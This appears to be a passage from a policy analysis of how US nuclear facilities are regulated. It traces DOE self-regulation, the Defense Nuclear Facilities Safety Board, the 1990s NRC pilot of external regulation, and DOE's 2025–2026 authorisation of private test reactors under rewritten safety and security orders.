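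Participants in an NRC proceeding can appeal the result to a federal court. Part 830 provides no similar appeal against DOE's approval of a contractor's analysis, so opponents have to look for another law that DOE may have broken. In the 1970s dispute over Hanford's waste tanks, for instance, the environmental group lost its argument about licensing and won only on the environmental statement.

DOE and the NRC can both refuse to let a plant operate. In some ways DOE has more power over a contractor than the NRC has over a utility, because DOE can direct the work, cut the funding or hire someone else. But while an NRC refusal to approve a reactor costs a private company money, a DOE refusal to approve a waste plant delays DOE's own cleanup, and its leaders must explain the delay to Congress.

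### Fees, penalties and indemnity

DOE typically reimburses the costs of the contractors that run its sites and pays them a fee on top. If a contractor performs badly, DOE can reduce the fee or decline to renew the contract. This gives DOE leverage in everyday matters that a regulator may find too small to punish. But DOE also uses the fee to reward finishing work on time, so a contractor has to weigh safety against other ways of earning the fee.

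The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 added civil penalties, which are fines an agency can impose without a criminal trial. DOE set out the procedures in a 1993 rule called Part 820. DOE can now fine contractors, subcontractors and suppliers that break its nuclear safety rules, and serious violations can lead to criminal penalties. For nonprofit contractors, such as many of the universities that run laboratories, the law caps civil penalties at the fees they earn under the contract in a year.

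These penalties do not apply to DOE itself. If DOE runs a facility without a contractor, Part 830 makes DOE responsible for following the rules, but a fine would only move money from one part of the government to another. When a contractor runs the facility, DOE's decisions about budgets and deadlines may have contributed to a violation. The contractor still pays the fine, and the officials who made those decisions face at most internal discipline.

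Contractors also have indemnity, a government promise to cover their legal liability to the public for nuclear accidents, up to a limit set by law. The U.S. Code defines this liability to include claims from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation, but not workers' compensation claims by employees at the site. Without indemnity, few companies would risk running a plutonium plant for a modest fee, since one accident could bankrupt them.

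DOE treats its safety rules as part of this bargain. In *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), it explained why it would not attach expiry dates to Part 820, Part 830 and Part 835, its radiation protection rule. It said the rules support the Price-Anderson indemnity, and the possibility of a lapse could have a "chilling effect on the market". Contractors therefore have their own reasons to want DOE to keep the rules.

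Indemnity covers claims arising from an accident, not civil penalties for breaking a rule. Federal contracting rules also generally prevent a contractor from charging a penalty back to the government. A penalty is therefore a real loss for the contractor, though it works differently from a fine on a private licensee.

A utility that owns a reactor pays for NRC fines, repairs and insurance with its own money, and loses income whenever the plant is shut. Price-Anderson limits its liability too, but the utility still bears many costs of poor safety that the government bears for a DOE contractor. If a contractor earns an annual fee of $20 million and DOE fines it $300,000, it loses 1.5 per cent of the fee that DOE paid, while DOE still pays for the repairs and the delay.

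A fine can also damage the contractor's reputation when it bids for other government work, which may matter more to a large company than the money. But this threat depends on DOE's willingness to replace an experienced contractor, and few companies can run a weapons plant or a large nuclear laboratory.

The Secretary of Energy also decides whether an accident at a DOE site is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a legal category for accidents involving radioactive releases and substantial damage off site. This classification can deprive defendants of some legal defences and so make it easier for victims to win compensation. No court can review the Secretary's decision. The NRC has the same unreviewable power over accidents at the plants it licenses, but it does not own those plants or indemnify its own contractors to run them.

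### The contamination record

Hanford produced 67 tons of plutonium between the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The site still has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked, Dailyfly reports. In 1998 GAO expected that cleaning up the pollution across DOE's sites would take decades and billions of dollars. A DOE advisory committee had concluded in 1995 that the contamination and its costs were clear evidence that self-regulation had failed.

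Self-regulation only partly explains Hanford's waste problems from the early decades. Managers in the 1940s and 1950s were rushing to build weapons, and the country had few laws on hazardous waste. Private factories also dumped waste in ways that later became illegal. An outside regulator might have asked for better tanks, but it would have had few established standards to enforce. Making plutonium on Hanford's scale would also have produced waste under any regulator.

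Self-regulation is more to blame for what happened after officials knew about the damage. The Senate committee that drafted the 1974 reorganisation knew that tanks were leaking, yet left them under ERDA's control. Congress passed a general hazardous waste law in 1976 that applied to private companies, but DOE operated as though its own sites were exempt until a 1984 lawsuit made it subject to the law. GAO found that DOE and its predecessors paid little attention to the environmental consequences of their work before that lawsuit.

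The Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, provides clearer evidence because the standards were in place by then. FBI agents searched the plant in 1989. Rockwell International, the contractor that ran it for DOE, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes, but DOE itself did not. Although DOE owned the site, paid Rockwell and supervised its work, it took a criminal investigation from outside the department to bring the case. The plea establishes that Rockwell broke the law, but not how much of the site's contamination resulted from its crimes.

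Fernald, in Ohio, is harder to judge because it processed uranium for weapons from the early 1950s until 1989, both before and after modern environmental law took effect. Some of its contamination dates from years when few companies would have faced strict rules, and some from years when DOE had standards it could have followed.

The old contamination, such as that at Hanford in the 1950s or Rocky Flats in the 1980s, predates the present rules, so it is not a direct test of how well they work. DOE relied mainly on internal directives until it adopted Part 830 in stages between 1994 and 2001, after the 1988 amendments and criticism from the National Academy of Sciences. The present system has written requirements, penalties for contractors and an oversight office outside the programmes.

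In September 2021 the DNFSB published a technical report on weaknesses in the safety analysis for Hanford's tanks. Four years later, its inspectors reported that H2C was still working on some of the issues. Complex analyses take time to revise, and the delay does not prove that the tanks were unsafe. However, the board could only press for faster progress. DOE could have ordered it, but was also responsible for keeping the cleanup moving.

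## The advisory board and the NRC trial at Department of Energy sites

Since 1988 the main outside check on nuclear safety at DOE's weapons sites has been an advisory body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). In the 1990s DOE proposed going further by putting all its nuclear facilities under NRC regulation. The NRC tested the arrangement at three sites, but DOE then dropped the proposal.

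### How the safety board works

By the late 1980s Congress was alarmed about conditions at the plants that made nuclear weapons and their materials, and two Senate committees drafted bills for a safety board. DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998), a report to Congress, says that the Armed Services Committee wanted the board only to advise, leaving final decisions to the Secretary of Energy. That view prevailed. The committee thought DOE had managed safety well, and it quoted the National Academy of Sciences on how few workdays the contractors at DOE's production reactors lost to injuries. But injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of a rare nuclear accident or a slow leak from a waste tank.

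The defence authorisation act of September 1988 created the board. It has five seats for experts in nuclear safety, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. According to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a DOE presentation (Sosson, 2026), the law describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the defence sites. Congress thus acknowledged both roles and left them in place. The board's authority covers the weapons complex and DOE's nuclear waste storage, but not naval reactors, the transport of nuclear materials, or facilities that do no defence work, such as Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory in California.

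The board's staff visit sites, read documents and review the designs of new facilities before construction begins. The board can hold public hearings, issue subpoenas and require DOE to report to it. It settles many problems informally with DOE. For more serious problems, it can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation after considering whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it must also send its recommendation to the President and the Secretary of Defense.

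The Secretary can accept or reject a board recommendation, in whole or in part, but, as Exchange Monitor explains, DOE must respond publicly. When the Secretary accepts one, DOE writes a plan for carrying it out and the board monitors the work. If DOE later finds the work impracticable for budget reasons, the Secretary must tell the President and Congress. These duties make it embarrassing to ignore the board, but the board cannot set binding standards, license a facility, fine a contractor or order work to stop.

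By November 1998 the board had issued 38 sets of recommendations, 174 in all, and no Secretary had rejected any. The board regarded this as evidence that advice was enough. It may have had real influence, but it may also have asked mainly for things DOE would accept. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out, and DOE was still working on some of the 174.

Recommendation 95-2 urged DOE to build the protection of workers, the public and the environment into how contractors plan each job. In response, DOE began to require "authorization agreements" for its most hazardous facilities, in which DOE and the contractor agree on the safety conditions for the work. The DNFSB compared these agreements to licences. By November 1998, 40 agreements covered 77 facilities and activities. An earlier recommendation, 93-3, led to the first department-wide programme for checking the technical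 qualifications of DOE's safety staff. In both cases, DOE still approved and enforced the new arrangements.

Progress has been much slower at PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 2009 the board recommended that DOE reduce the risk of an earthquake starting a fire there and releasing plutonium. DOE accepted the recommendation and made some improvements, but the larger upgrades were still unfinished years later. In October 2025 the board sent DOE another report on PF-4 and was still reviewing the building's safety, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). By then Los Alamos was preparing to make more plutonium cores for warheads. The board could only keep reporting on the upgrades because it lacked a regulator's power to make them a condition of that work.

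### Disputes over access

The board needs access to DOE's facilities and documents to advise on safety. In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which set rules for how its staff and contractors dealt with the board. The order excluded less hazardous facilities and let DOE withhold documents about decisions it had not yet made. It also defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers most exposed to an accident. Board members objected that the 1988 law contained no such limits, and they held public hearings on the order.

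Congress sided with the board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The act specified that the board's work covers the safety of employees and contractors at the sites, and strengthened the board's right of access. DOE revised its order the same year. The Secretary must now give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that it considers necessary, according to the text quoted in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

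The dispute has nevertheless returned. In the summer of 2026 the board's chair told Congress that DOE had denied the board unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about DOE's nuclear site in Nevada. DOE argues that some of the requests fall outside the board's jurisdiction, according to nuclear-news, an anti-nuclear campaign website that calls the argument false. DOE may be right about particular requests, since the board's authority has limits. But the law lets the board judge what it needs, and a schedule of hazardous work is basic information for anyone inspecting that work.

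*The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, links the denials to DOE's push to make more nuclear weapons. It also criticises Project Velocity, in which DOE revised 46 internal directives and cancelled four more in August 2026. DOE describes the project as a shift from procedural compliance to accountability for performance. In a November letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked DOE's inspector general to examine how much contractors influenced the changes and whether the changes weakened safety protections.

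### The loss of a quorum

The board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, and returned to three members when Patricia Lee joined in September 2024. Its chair, Joyce Connery, then retired in January 2025. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the board had not been fully staffed since before the Covid-19 pandemic, so it has had vacancies under presidents of both parties.

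Acting chair Thomas Summers' term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). The fiscal 2020 act that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Exchange Monitor explains that Summers could have stayed if this had helped preserve a quorum, but the board had already lost it. The board still had only one member in August 2026, and the Arms Control Association complained in November that the White House had not nominated enough people to fill it.

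The law let the board issue formal recommendations for one year without a quorum. After that, the board could offer "only nonbinding advice", GAO warned in a passage quoted by The Spokesman-Review. DOE had to answer the board's formal recommendations, though it could reject them. It has no duty to answer informal advice, so losing the quorum removed much of the board's leverage.

The agency remains open, and its technical staff still inspect sites. Before he left, Summers gave senior officials limited powers, including the power to require reports from DOE, according to Exchange Monitor. Some of the board's troubles were internal. GAO found that earlier assessments had described a decline in its effectiveness, driven largely by dysfunctional relationships among the members, although by 2025 the agency had fixed most of the problems they identified. Still, a President can weaken the board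 by leaving seats empty, without asking Congress to change its powers. The President also nominates the NRC's members, but a utility must comply with its licence even when the commission has vacancies.

### From the 1994 bill to a trial

While the board worked through its early recommendations, DOE's leaders began to doubt that advice was enough. In 1993 the Secretary of Energy, Hazel O'Leary, announced that DOE would seek external regulation of worker safety. She also raised the possibility of NRC oversight with Congress that year, according to *Toward External Regulation of the Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, a history by DOE officials Stephens and Coleman.

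In February 1994 the chairman of the House Committee on Resources and three colleagues introduced a bill that would have required an NRC licence for every new DOE weapons or research facility. A presidential commission would have studied what to do about existing facilities. At a hearing in March, former NRC chairman John Ahearne supported NRC regulation, the DNFSB's chairman opposed it, and DOE asked for time to study the idea. The bill never left committee.

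O'Leary set up an advisory committee in January 1995, co-chaired by Ahearne. It held eight two-day public meetings and heard from a wide range of interested parties. The committee saw the contamination as evidence that self-regulation had failed, and concluded that DOE had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. In December it recommended external regulation of essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. Under its proposal, either the NRC or a restructured DNFSB would regulate the safety of facilities. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules at private companies, would protect workers in most cases. A DNFSB member on the committee dissented.

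O'Leary then asked a working group of 22 federal employees, most of them from DOE, to choose a regulator and plan the transition. The group compared two arrangements in detail. The NRC and the DNFSB could share the work permanently, at an estimated $50 million to $60 million a year, or the NRC could take over everything within about ten years, at $150 million to $200 million. Both estimates covered only the regulators' costs. The group chose the NRC despite the higher cost, and in December 1996 O'Leary announced that DOE would send Congress legislation.

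Under her plan, the NRC would have started with DOE's research facilities, then moved to cleanup sites and finally to weapons facilities. The DNFSB would have kept overseeing the weapons facilities during the transition and then merged into the NRC. This order would have let the NRC gain experience at simpler sites first. It also left the facilities with the strongest case for secrecy until last, when a new Secretary or Congress might have lost interest.

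The NRC voted in March 1997 to accept the role for certain facilities, provided it received enough money and staff. By then O'Leary had left office, and her more cautious successor, Federico Peña, replaced the promised legislation with a trial. The two agencies' agreement, enclosed with a letter from DOE's acting head (Moler, 1998), planned a two-year programme at six to ten facilities. At the end, DOE and the NRC would decide together whether to ask Congress for a new law, which gave DOE a veto over the outcome of a trial meant to test whether it should keep its own powers.

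### What the NRC found

The trial was an exercise in "simulated regulation". The NRC selected safety standards it thought suited the work and hazards at each facility. Its staff then inspected the facility and compared its rules, procedures and daily practices with those standards. The staff could not penalise DOE or its contractors for falling short, but would pass any significant safety findings to DOE, which would decide how to correct them. The trial also aimed to estimate costs, compare ways of dividing responsibility between DOE and its contractors, and identify any legal changes that real regulation would require.

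Inspections ran from October 1997 to January 1999, according to NRC (1999), and covered only three sites:

- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a civilian research laboratory that the University of California runs for DOE.
- The Radiochemical Engineering Development Center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where staff handle highly radioactive materials behind heavy shielding.
- The Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which stores used fuel from reactors elsewhere.

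None of the three was part of a defence programme, so the trial left out much of the work that had led people to call for a regulator.

The NRC found that all three facilities appeared to be operating safely. It could have licensed Berkeley and the Oak Ridge centre immediately, and the Savannah River basin after some changes. Testifying as the NRC's chairman in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, Dicus (1999) said that DOE's requirements, when followed, generally gave protection comparable to the NRC's own. She expected the NRC to require few changes at the trial sites. She also said that regulating a whole site would be more efficient than regulating one building, because buildings share services such as emergency planning and waste management.

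Some problems would have been harder to solve. DOE sites contain buried contamination and abandoned buildings that could take decades to clean up. The NRC's rules for closing a facility generally aimed to make the land safe for any use, which might not be realistic at some of these places. Congress would also have had to decide how accident indemnity would work, and the NRC would have had to avoid conflicts of interest in its other dealings with DOE.

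Some commissioners worried that the results sounded too reassuring. In NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), the transcript of a public meeting that March, Dicus warned that the three sites were probably not representative. She believed that many other DOE facilities did not meet the level of safety the NRC would prefer and would be very costly to bring under its regulation. Another commissioner, Nils Diaz, objected to the phrase "operating safely" because the NRC normally says only that it has found no significant weaknesses.

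At the same meeting, NRC chairman Shirley Jackson asked what the NRC would add if DOE was already running the facilities safely. Carl Paperiello, who led the presentation, pointed to a well-defined process, openness and public confidence. These are real benefits, but inspectors cannot measure them on a visit. A trial at well-run sites could show that NRC regulation was workable there, but it was unlikely to show a large gain in safety.

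Other inspections gave stronger evidence that outsiders could find problems DOE had missed or tolerated. *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999), a GAO testimony, describes OSHA's parallel visits to Oak Ridge and Berkeley. At Oak Ridge, OSHA found 75 violations of its workplace rules and classed 54 as serious, including two that needed immediate correction. It calculated simulated fines of $75,000 for Oak Ridge and $58,000 for Berkeley. OSHA officials said they would expect similar findings at commercial sites of that size, so DOE was not unusually careless. But a commercial employer would have had to pay the fines and correct the hazards by a deadline.

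The NRC also reviewed a research reactor at DOE's Brookhaven laboratory in New York, separately from the trial. Its staff found no significant safety problem but several apparent breaches of DOE's and the laboratory's own rules. An outside inspector can reveal such breaches even when the rules themselves are sound.

### The disagreement over cost

DOE and the NRC agreed on most of the physical facts about the three sites but disagreed about the cost of regulating them. DOE estimated that it would spend $7 million to $23 million on the transition, assuming few upgrades, and then $2 million to $4 million a year on inspections. The NRC thought these estimates were too high. It put its own costs at about $2 million for the transition and less than $1 million a year for inspections.

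The largest disputed sum was at Berkeley, where DOE warned that the NRC might force the laboratory to dismantle two disused particle accelerators early, at a cost of up to $75 million. Jones found that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle them and that the figure came from a 1992 report. Laboratory staff had given DOE newer data that put the cost at about half as much. The NRC had also told DOE that it would probably waive any requirement to dismantle the accelerators early, since they posed little risk.

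DOE also counted about $4 million for new radiation alarms at Oak Ridge, although the NRC had said it would probably waive that requirement too. DOE had some reason to plan for an inflexible regulator, because an informal assurance does not bind the officials who later write a licence. But its estimates of the cost of external regulation included costs it would face anyway and costs it would probably avoid. Jones concluded that the estimates appeared inflated.

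The cost also depended on who held the licence. Edward McGaffigan, another NRC commissioner, warned that if DOE became the licensee and kept all its own orders and inspectors, the NRC would only add another layer of oversight. If the University of California held the licence for Berkeley, the NRC could treat the laboratory much like a large university that uses radioactive materials. Paperiello estimated that this would take about a fifth of one employee's time. DOE would have had to give up much of its own supervision to achieve this saving, but McGaffigan thought the department had assumed throughout the trial that it would give up nothing.

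Meanwhile, DOE's leaders had changed their position. In August 1998 Moler wrote that external regulation would bring "clear benefits". The following month DOE told GAO that it would propose legislation covering its single-purpose research laboratories. But in February 1999 a new Secretary, Bill Richardson, wrote to Congress that the trial had not shown many of the expected benefits and that costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them. He cited unresolved questions about licensing and about upgrading old facilities. DOE cancelled the remaining trials and promised to improve its own safety management, including by creating a new safety council under the Secretary.

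McGaffigan complained in March that the report on Berkeley had been ready for most of a year while the NRC waited for DOE to agree to it. Jeffrey Merrifield, a fellow commissioner who had followed the trial as a Senate aide, said he was shocked that the conclusions had changed without any new information from the sites. The agencies had planned a joint report but published separate ones. Richardson was right that the trial had produced little direct evidence of safer facilities. But Jones found that DOE's reports were mostly about costs, with little about benefits. Laboratory officials at Berkeley and Oak Ridge valued the credibility an outside regulator would bring.

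### The case against regulating defence work

The DNFSB had made a different case against external regulation in its 1998 report, which Congress had requested. The board concentrated on weapons facilities and argued that the greatest danger was delay from the NRC's hearings and appeals. It cited a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose developers failed to obtain a licence after several years of proceedings. The board feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use the same process to obstruct weapons work. In a 1997 lawsuit over the programme to maintain existing warheads, government lawyers had argued that even a modest delay could have serious effects.

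The board also objected that the NRC would have no stake in the success of the weapons programme. If the NRC refused a licence, it could in effect overrule the President and Congress on a matter of national security. The 1995 advisory committee had seen this independence as the main advantage of an outside regulator, because a body without responsibility for DOE's missions could give safety consistent attention. The board and the committee disagreed about who should decide when safety and the weapons programme conflict, and inspections alone could not resolve that.

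The board cited DOE estimates that NRC regulation of all DOE nuclear facilities would cost DOE between $2.7 billion and $4.3 billion over the first ten years. The board itself had spent less than $15 million a year. It added that fining DOE would take money away from cleanup and safety work. The board also had an interest in the outcome, since O'Leary's plan would have abolished it. But a DNFSB (2002) speech repeated much of the argument after that threat had passed, and cited DOE's good radiation safety record as a reason not to change the system.

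The trial weakened the argument about cost, at least for simple civilian sites, where the NRC expected few changes and GAO found DOE's figures inflated. It is much less informative about weapons plants. Dicus and McGaffigan themselves expected the older and more complex defence sites to be harder to regulate than the trial facilities. A better comparison may be the two uranium enrichment plants that DOE had leased to a company and the NRC already regulated. DOE's analysts attributed up to 16 per cent of annual operating costs there to regulation.

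The trial did not test the argument about delay, because the NRC held no licensing hearings, nobody could appeal, and the inspectors had no power to stop work. In March 1999 the NRC did license a DOE facility in Idaho to store damaged fuel from the Three Mile Island accident, but the US nuclear deterrent did not depend on when that facility opened.

The objection about delay also applies more to the NRC's procedures than to external regulation itself. The board assumed that DOE would face roughly the same hearings as a utility, which is a fair reading of what the NRC and DOE had proposed. Congress could instead have given the NRC power to inspect and order repairs while limiting hearings on classified work, or let the President override a refusal for stated reasons of national security. Limiting hearings would reduce public participation, and frequent overrides would make the regulator less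 independent, but DOE would no longer be the sole judge of its own safety.

The board's claim that an advisory system worked well depended on conditions in 1998, when the board had all five members and four successive Secretaries had been willing to accept its recommendations. In 2026 it had one member and was in a dispute with DOE over access. The 1998 report had also argued that DOE could build public trust through local citizen advisory boards rather than another regulator. In August 2026 DOE took away the right of local groups to choose their own representatives on the Hanford board, and the White House was to pick about 20 members from 25 applicants (Cary, *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*). DOE said the change would give more influence to people living closest to the site. DOE was able to make the change because it controls how the Hanford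 board is made up, even though the board's role is to advise DOE.

### Why no law followed

Only Congress could end DOE's exemption, and after February 1999 few powerful people in government were asking it to. O'Leary had wanted external regulation, Peña had wanted to test it, and Richardson decided against it. DOE and the NRC had planned to draft the legislation together, so without DOE's support, members of Congress would have had to write a complicated bill themselves and defend it against the department that knew the facilities best.

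The NRC was not eager enough to replace DOE as sponsor. Dicus told Congress in July 1999 that the NRC could regulate DOE's nuclear facilities but did not seek the work. Its inflation-adjusted budget was the lowest it had ever been and its staff was the smallest in 20 years, so new duties without new money might have weakened its supervision of commercial reactors.

The committees with the most influence over weapons sites were also content with the existing arrangement. The 1994 bill had come from the House Resources Committee, and neither armed services committee had taken it up. In its report on the defence bill for fiscal year 1999, the Senate Armed Services Committee praised the DNFSB for providing "exceptional and effective external oversight" with about 0.1 per cent of the defence nuclear budget. The board had told Congress that it did not need stronger powers, which made it harder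 for others to argue for them.

Jones urged Congress to consider a narrower law for the kinds of civilian facility in the trial. This would have avoided the objections about national security, but it would have left most of the contaminated sites under DOE's control. The people most worried about those sites therefore had less reason to fight for it. Congress had already taken a smaller step in 1997, when negotiators on DOE's budget directed that nuclear facilities whose construction began in 2000 or later should meet the NRC's licensing standards, but did not give the NRC the power to enforce them.

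## The shift of reactor approval to the Department of Energy since 2025

Congress left DOE's exemption from NRC licensing in place after the trial of the 1990s. DOE had normally used the exemption for a few reactors on government land. Since 2025, DOE has also used it to authorise reactors that private companies design, pay for and hope to sell. Over the same period, the White House has gained much more control over the NRC.

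### The executive orders of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. Three of them affected who approves reactors and how:

- Under Executive Order 14301, DOE had to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal that all three reach criticality by 4 July 2026. A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself.
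- Under Executive Order 14299, the Defense Department must start operating a reactor at a domestic military base by 30 September 2028. DOE must identify federal sites and AI data-centre sites suitable for reactors.
- Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to license reactors faster, revise its regulations and reduce its staff, according to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also directs the agency not to revisit risks that DOE or the Defense Department has already addressed.

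An executive order cannot change a statute, so DOE and the military had to find authority for their programmes in existing law.

### The legal basis for each programme

DOE relies on sections 11s and 110a of the Atomic Energy Act, which exempt the department and its contractors from NRC licensing. Its Reactor Pilot Program extends this exemption to private developers by contract. In August 2025 DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies. The companies pay their own costs and receive a DOE authorisation instead of an NRC licence. DOE officials had told the industry in June that the programme would include reactors outside the national laboratories, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*.

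The contractor exemption covers only work done for DOE. It clearly applies to a company that DOE pays to run a plutonium plant, but less clearly to a start-up that pays for its own reactor to develop its own product.

Section 202 of the 1974 Act sets a further limit by reserving commercial demonstration reactors for the NRC. Orrick concludes that DOE may not use its exemption to avoid NRC licensing for projects aimed at commercial deployment. DOE treats the pilot reactors as tests and says commercial versions will need an NRC licence, according to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*. But a test can also help prove a commercial design. Aalo Atomics, one of the companies, says its test reactor demonstrated the nuclear components of the 10-megawatt units it intends to build for AI data centres, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated,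 DOE Says*.

If courts applied the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Hanford's waste tanks to reactors, they would give great weight to DOE's own description of a project, although section 202 uses different wording for reactors.

Selling electricity raises a similar problem. DOE can sell power that a reactor produces incidentally, but Orrick says the law is unclear about when producing power becomes the reactor's main purpose and puts it under NRC jurisdiction. The question may soon matter, because Aalo plans a second reactor at Idaho National Laboratory that would power a data centre there in 2027.

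Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act separately lets the President authorise the Defense Department to make, acquire or operate reactors for military purposes, and section 110b exempts them from NRC licensing. The Navy's propulsion reactors are the best-known example. The Defense Department has more latitude than DOE, since it can sell some power to civilians as long as the reactor's main mission is military.

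The Army is using this authority for Project Janus, which will place reactors on US bases. It will pay developers when they reach agreed milestones, and the developers will bear any cost overruns. Neither DOE's accident indemnity nor the NRC's equivalent covers the developers automatically. The Army could seek power to indemnify them under a law on unusually hazardous work. It could also run the project under DOE's auspices so that DOE's indemnity applies, as the military did for an earlier reactor, Project Pele.

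### How DOE approves the pilot reactors

A developer in the pilot program goes through five stages: a partnership agreement, a nuclear safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review. The last three resemble the steps DOE uses for its own plants. But DOE had a presidential deadline, and Brumfiel reported that about 30 of its experts, with around a dozen on loan from the NRC, were reviewing 11 designs.

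Each company also had a DOE "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The team's members reported directly to the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, who was responsible for meeting the deadline. A reviewer who wanted more time might therefore have had to resist pressure from the top of the department. Wright had served on the board of Oklo, one of the pilot companies. Oklo told ProPublica that he stepped down when the Senate confirmed him.

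DOE has announced an exclusion for advanced reactors under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors*. The exclusion weakens one of the few tools outsiders have used against DOE's nuclear projects.

By late November 2026 seven new reactors had reached criticality and three more were close, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account of the programme. Five of the seven came from the pilot and its successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

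| Reactor | Developer | Site | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada | Critical in April and May |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | Critical on 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | Critical on 4 July |
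| Groves-1 | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | Critical on 5 August |
| eVinci, one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | Nevada | Critical on 24 August |
| MARVEL | Idaho National Laboratory | Idaho National Laboratory | Criticality expected in December |
| Kaleidos | Radiant | Idaho National Laboratory | In readiness review |
| Last Energy's pilot reactor | Last Energy | Texas A&M University | Readiness review remaining |

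DOE met the President's goal, which many people had thought impossible, but this is little evidence of safety at full power. The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's test, like those of Antares and Valar, as a "zero-power" demonstration, which means the reactor produced almost no heat. Such a reactor also builds up little of the radioactive material that makes a serious accident dangerous. Radiant's Kaleidos will be a harder test. In October DOE approved its safety analysis for full-power operation, the first such approval in the industry.

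Supporters argue that small tests are valuable for this reason. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* points out that nuclear companies have often gone straight from paper designs to full-scale commercial plants, where unresolved problems cost the most. A cheap prototype lets them find these problems earlier. This is a good argument for building test reactors, but it does not explain why the department promoting them should also approve them.

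### The rewritten safety and security directives

DOE governs its reactors through federal regulations, such as Part 830, and internal directives called orders. It must give the public notice and a chance to comment before it changes a regulation, but it can change an order without doing either. In the second half of 2025, DOE rewrote the orders for the pilot reactors and shared them with the companies without publishing them. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of these orders and revealed them on National Public Radio (NPR) on 28 January 2026.

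DOE cut more than 750 pages from its orders, leaving them about a third as long as before. It condensed seven security directives, totaling over 500 pages, into one 23-page order. It removed detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours, and reduced whole chapters on physical barriers to bullet points. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was particularly worried about security because several of the designs use uranium enriched to a higher level, which thieves might want.

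DOE also dropped the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which often reduces exposure to well below the legal limit. Without it, companies can use less shielding and give workers longer shifts. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office under President Biden, agreed that the rule should be reconsidered because some operators had applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, said that it had cost the industry money but had not been a big problem. Wright approved the change in a January memo, but DOE appears to have started removing the rule from the orders as early as August.

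Other changes are harder to justify as removing excess caution. DOE no longer requires each critical safety system to have a designated engineer responsible for understanding it. It had banned most radioactive discharges into public sewers, but now says only that operators should avoid them. Official accident investigations now begin when a worker receives four times the legal dose, up from twice, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*.

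An experienced reviewer can ask for more than the rules require, so a shorter rulebook is not necessarily weaker. But a reviewer with a deadline and a vague rule has little to cite when a company objects. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, argued that the new standards were hard to enforce and left companies with significant discretion. Former NRC chairman Christopher Hanson doubted that the cuts would even save time, because detailed rules had shown contractors how to comply.

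DOE published the orders about a month after Brumfiel's report. It said it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security. NPR replied that the copies it had seen were marked "Approved" and had no sign that they were drafts. DOE may well have continued to revise them, but the companies had a chance to respond before the public knew the orders existed.

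ProPublica found from internal documents that DOE has also considered raising the public's radiation exposure limit fivefold. Staff estimated in a presentation that the change could cut the cost of some reactors by up to 5 per cent. ProPublica's sources said DOE left its radiation health experts out of the deliberations. A DOE spokesperson said its standards followed sound science and focused on protecting people and the environment.

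### Pressure on the NRC

In June 2025 Trump fired Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No President had fired an NRC commissioner before. Trump's team said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". In September the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them too if they disagreed with him, including over safety rules.

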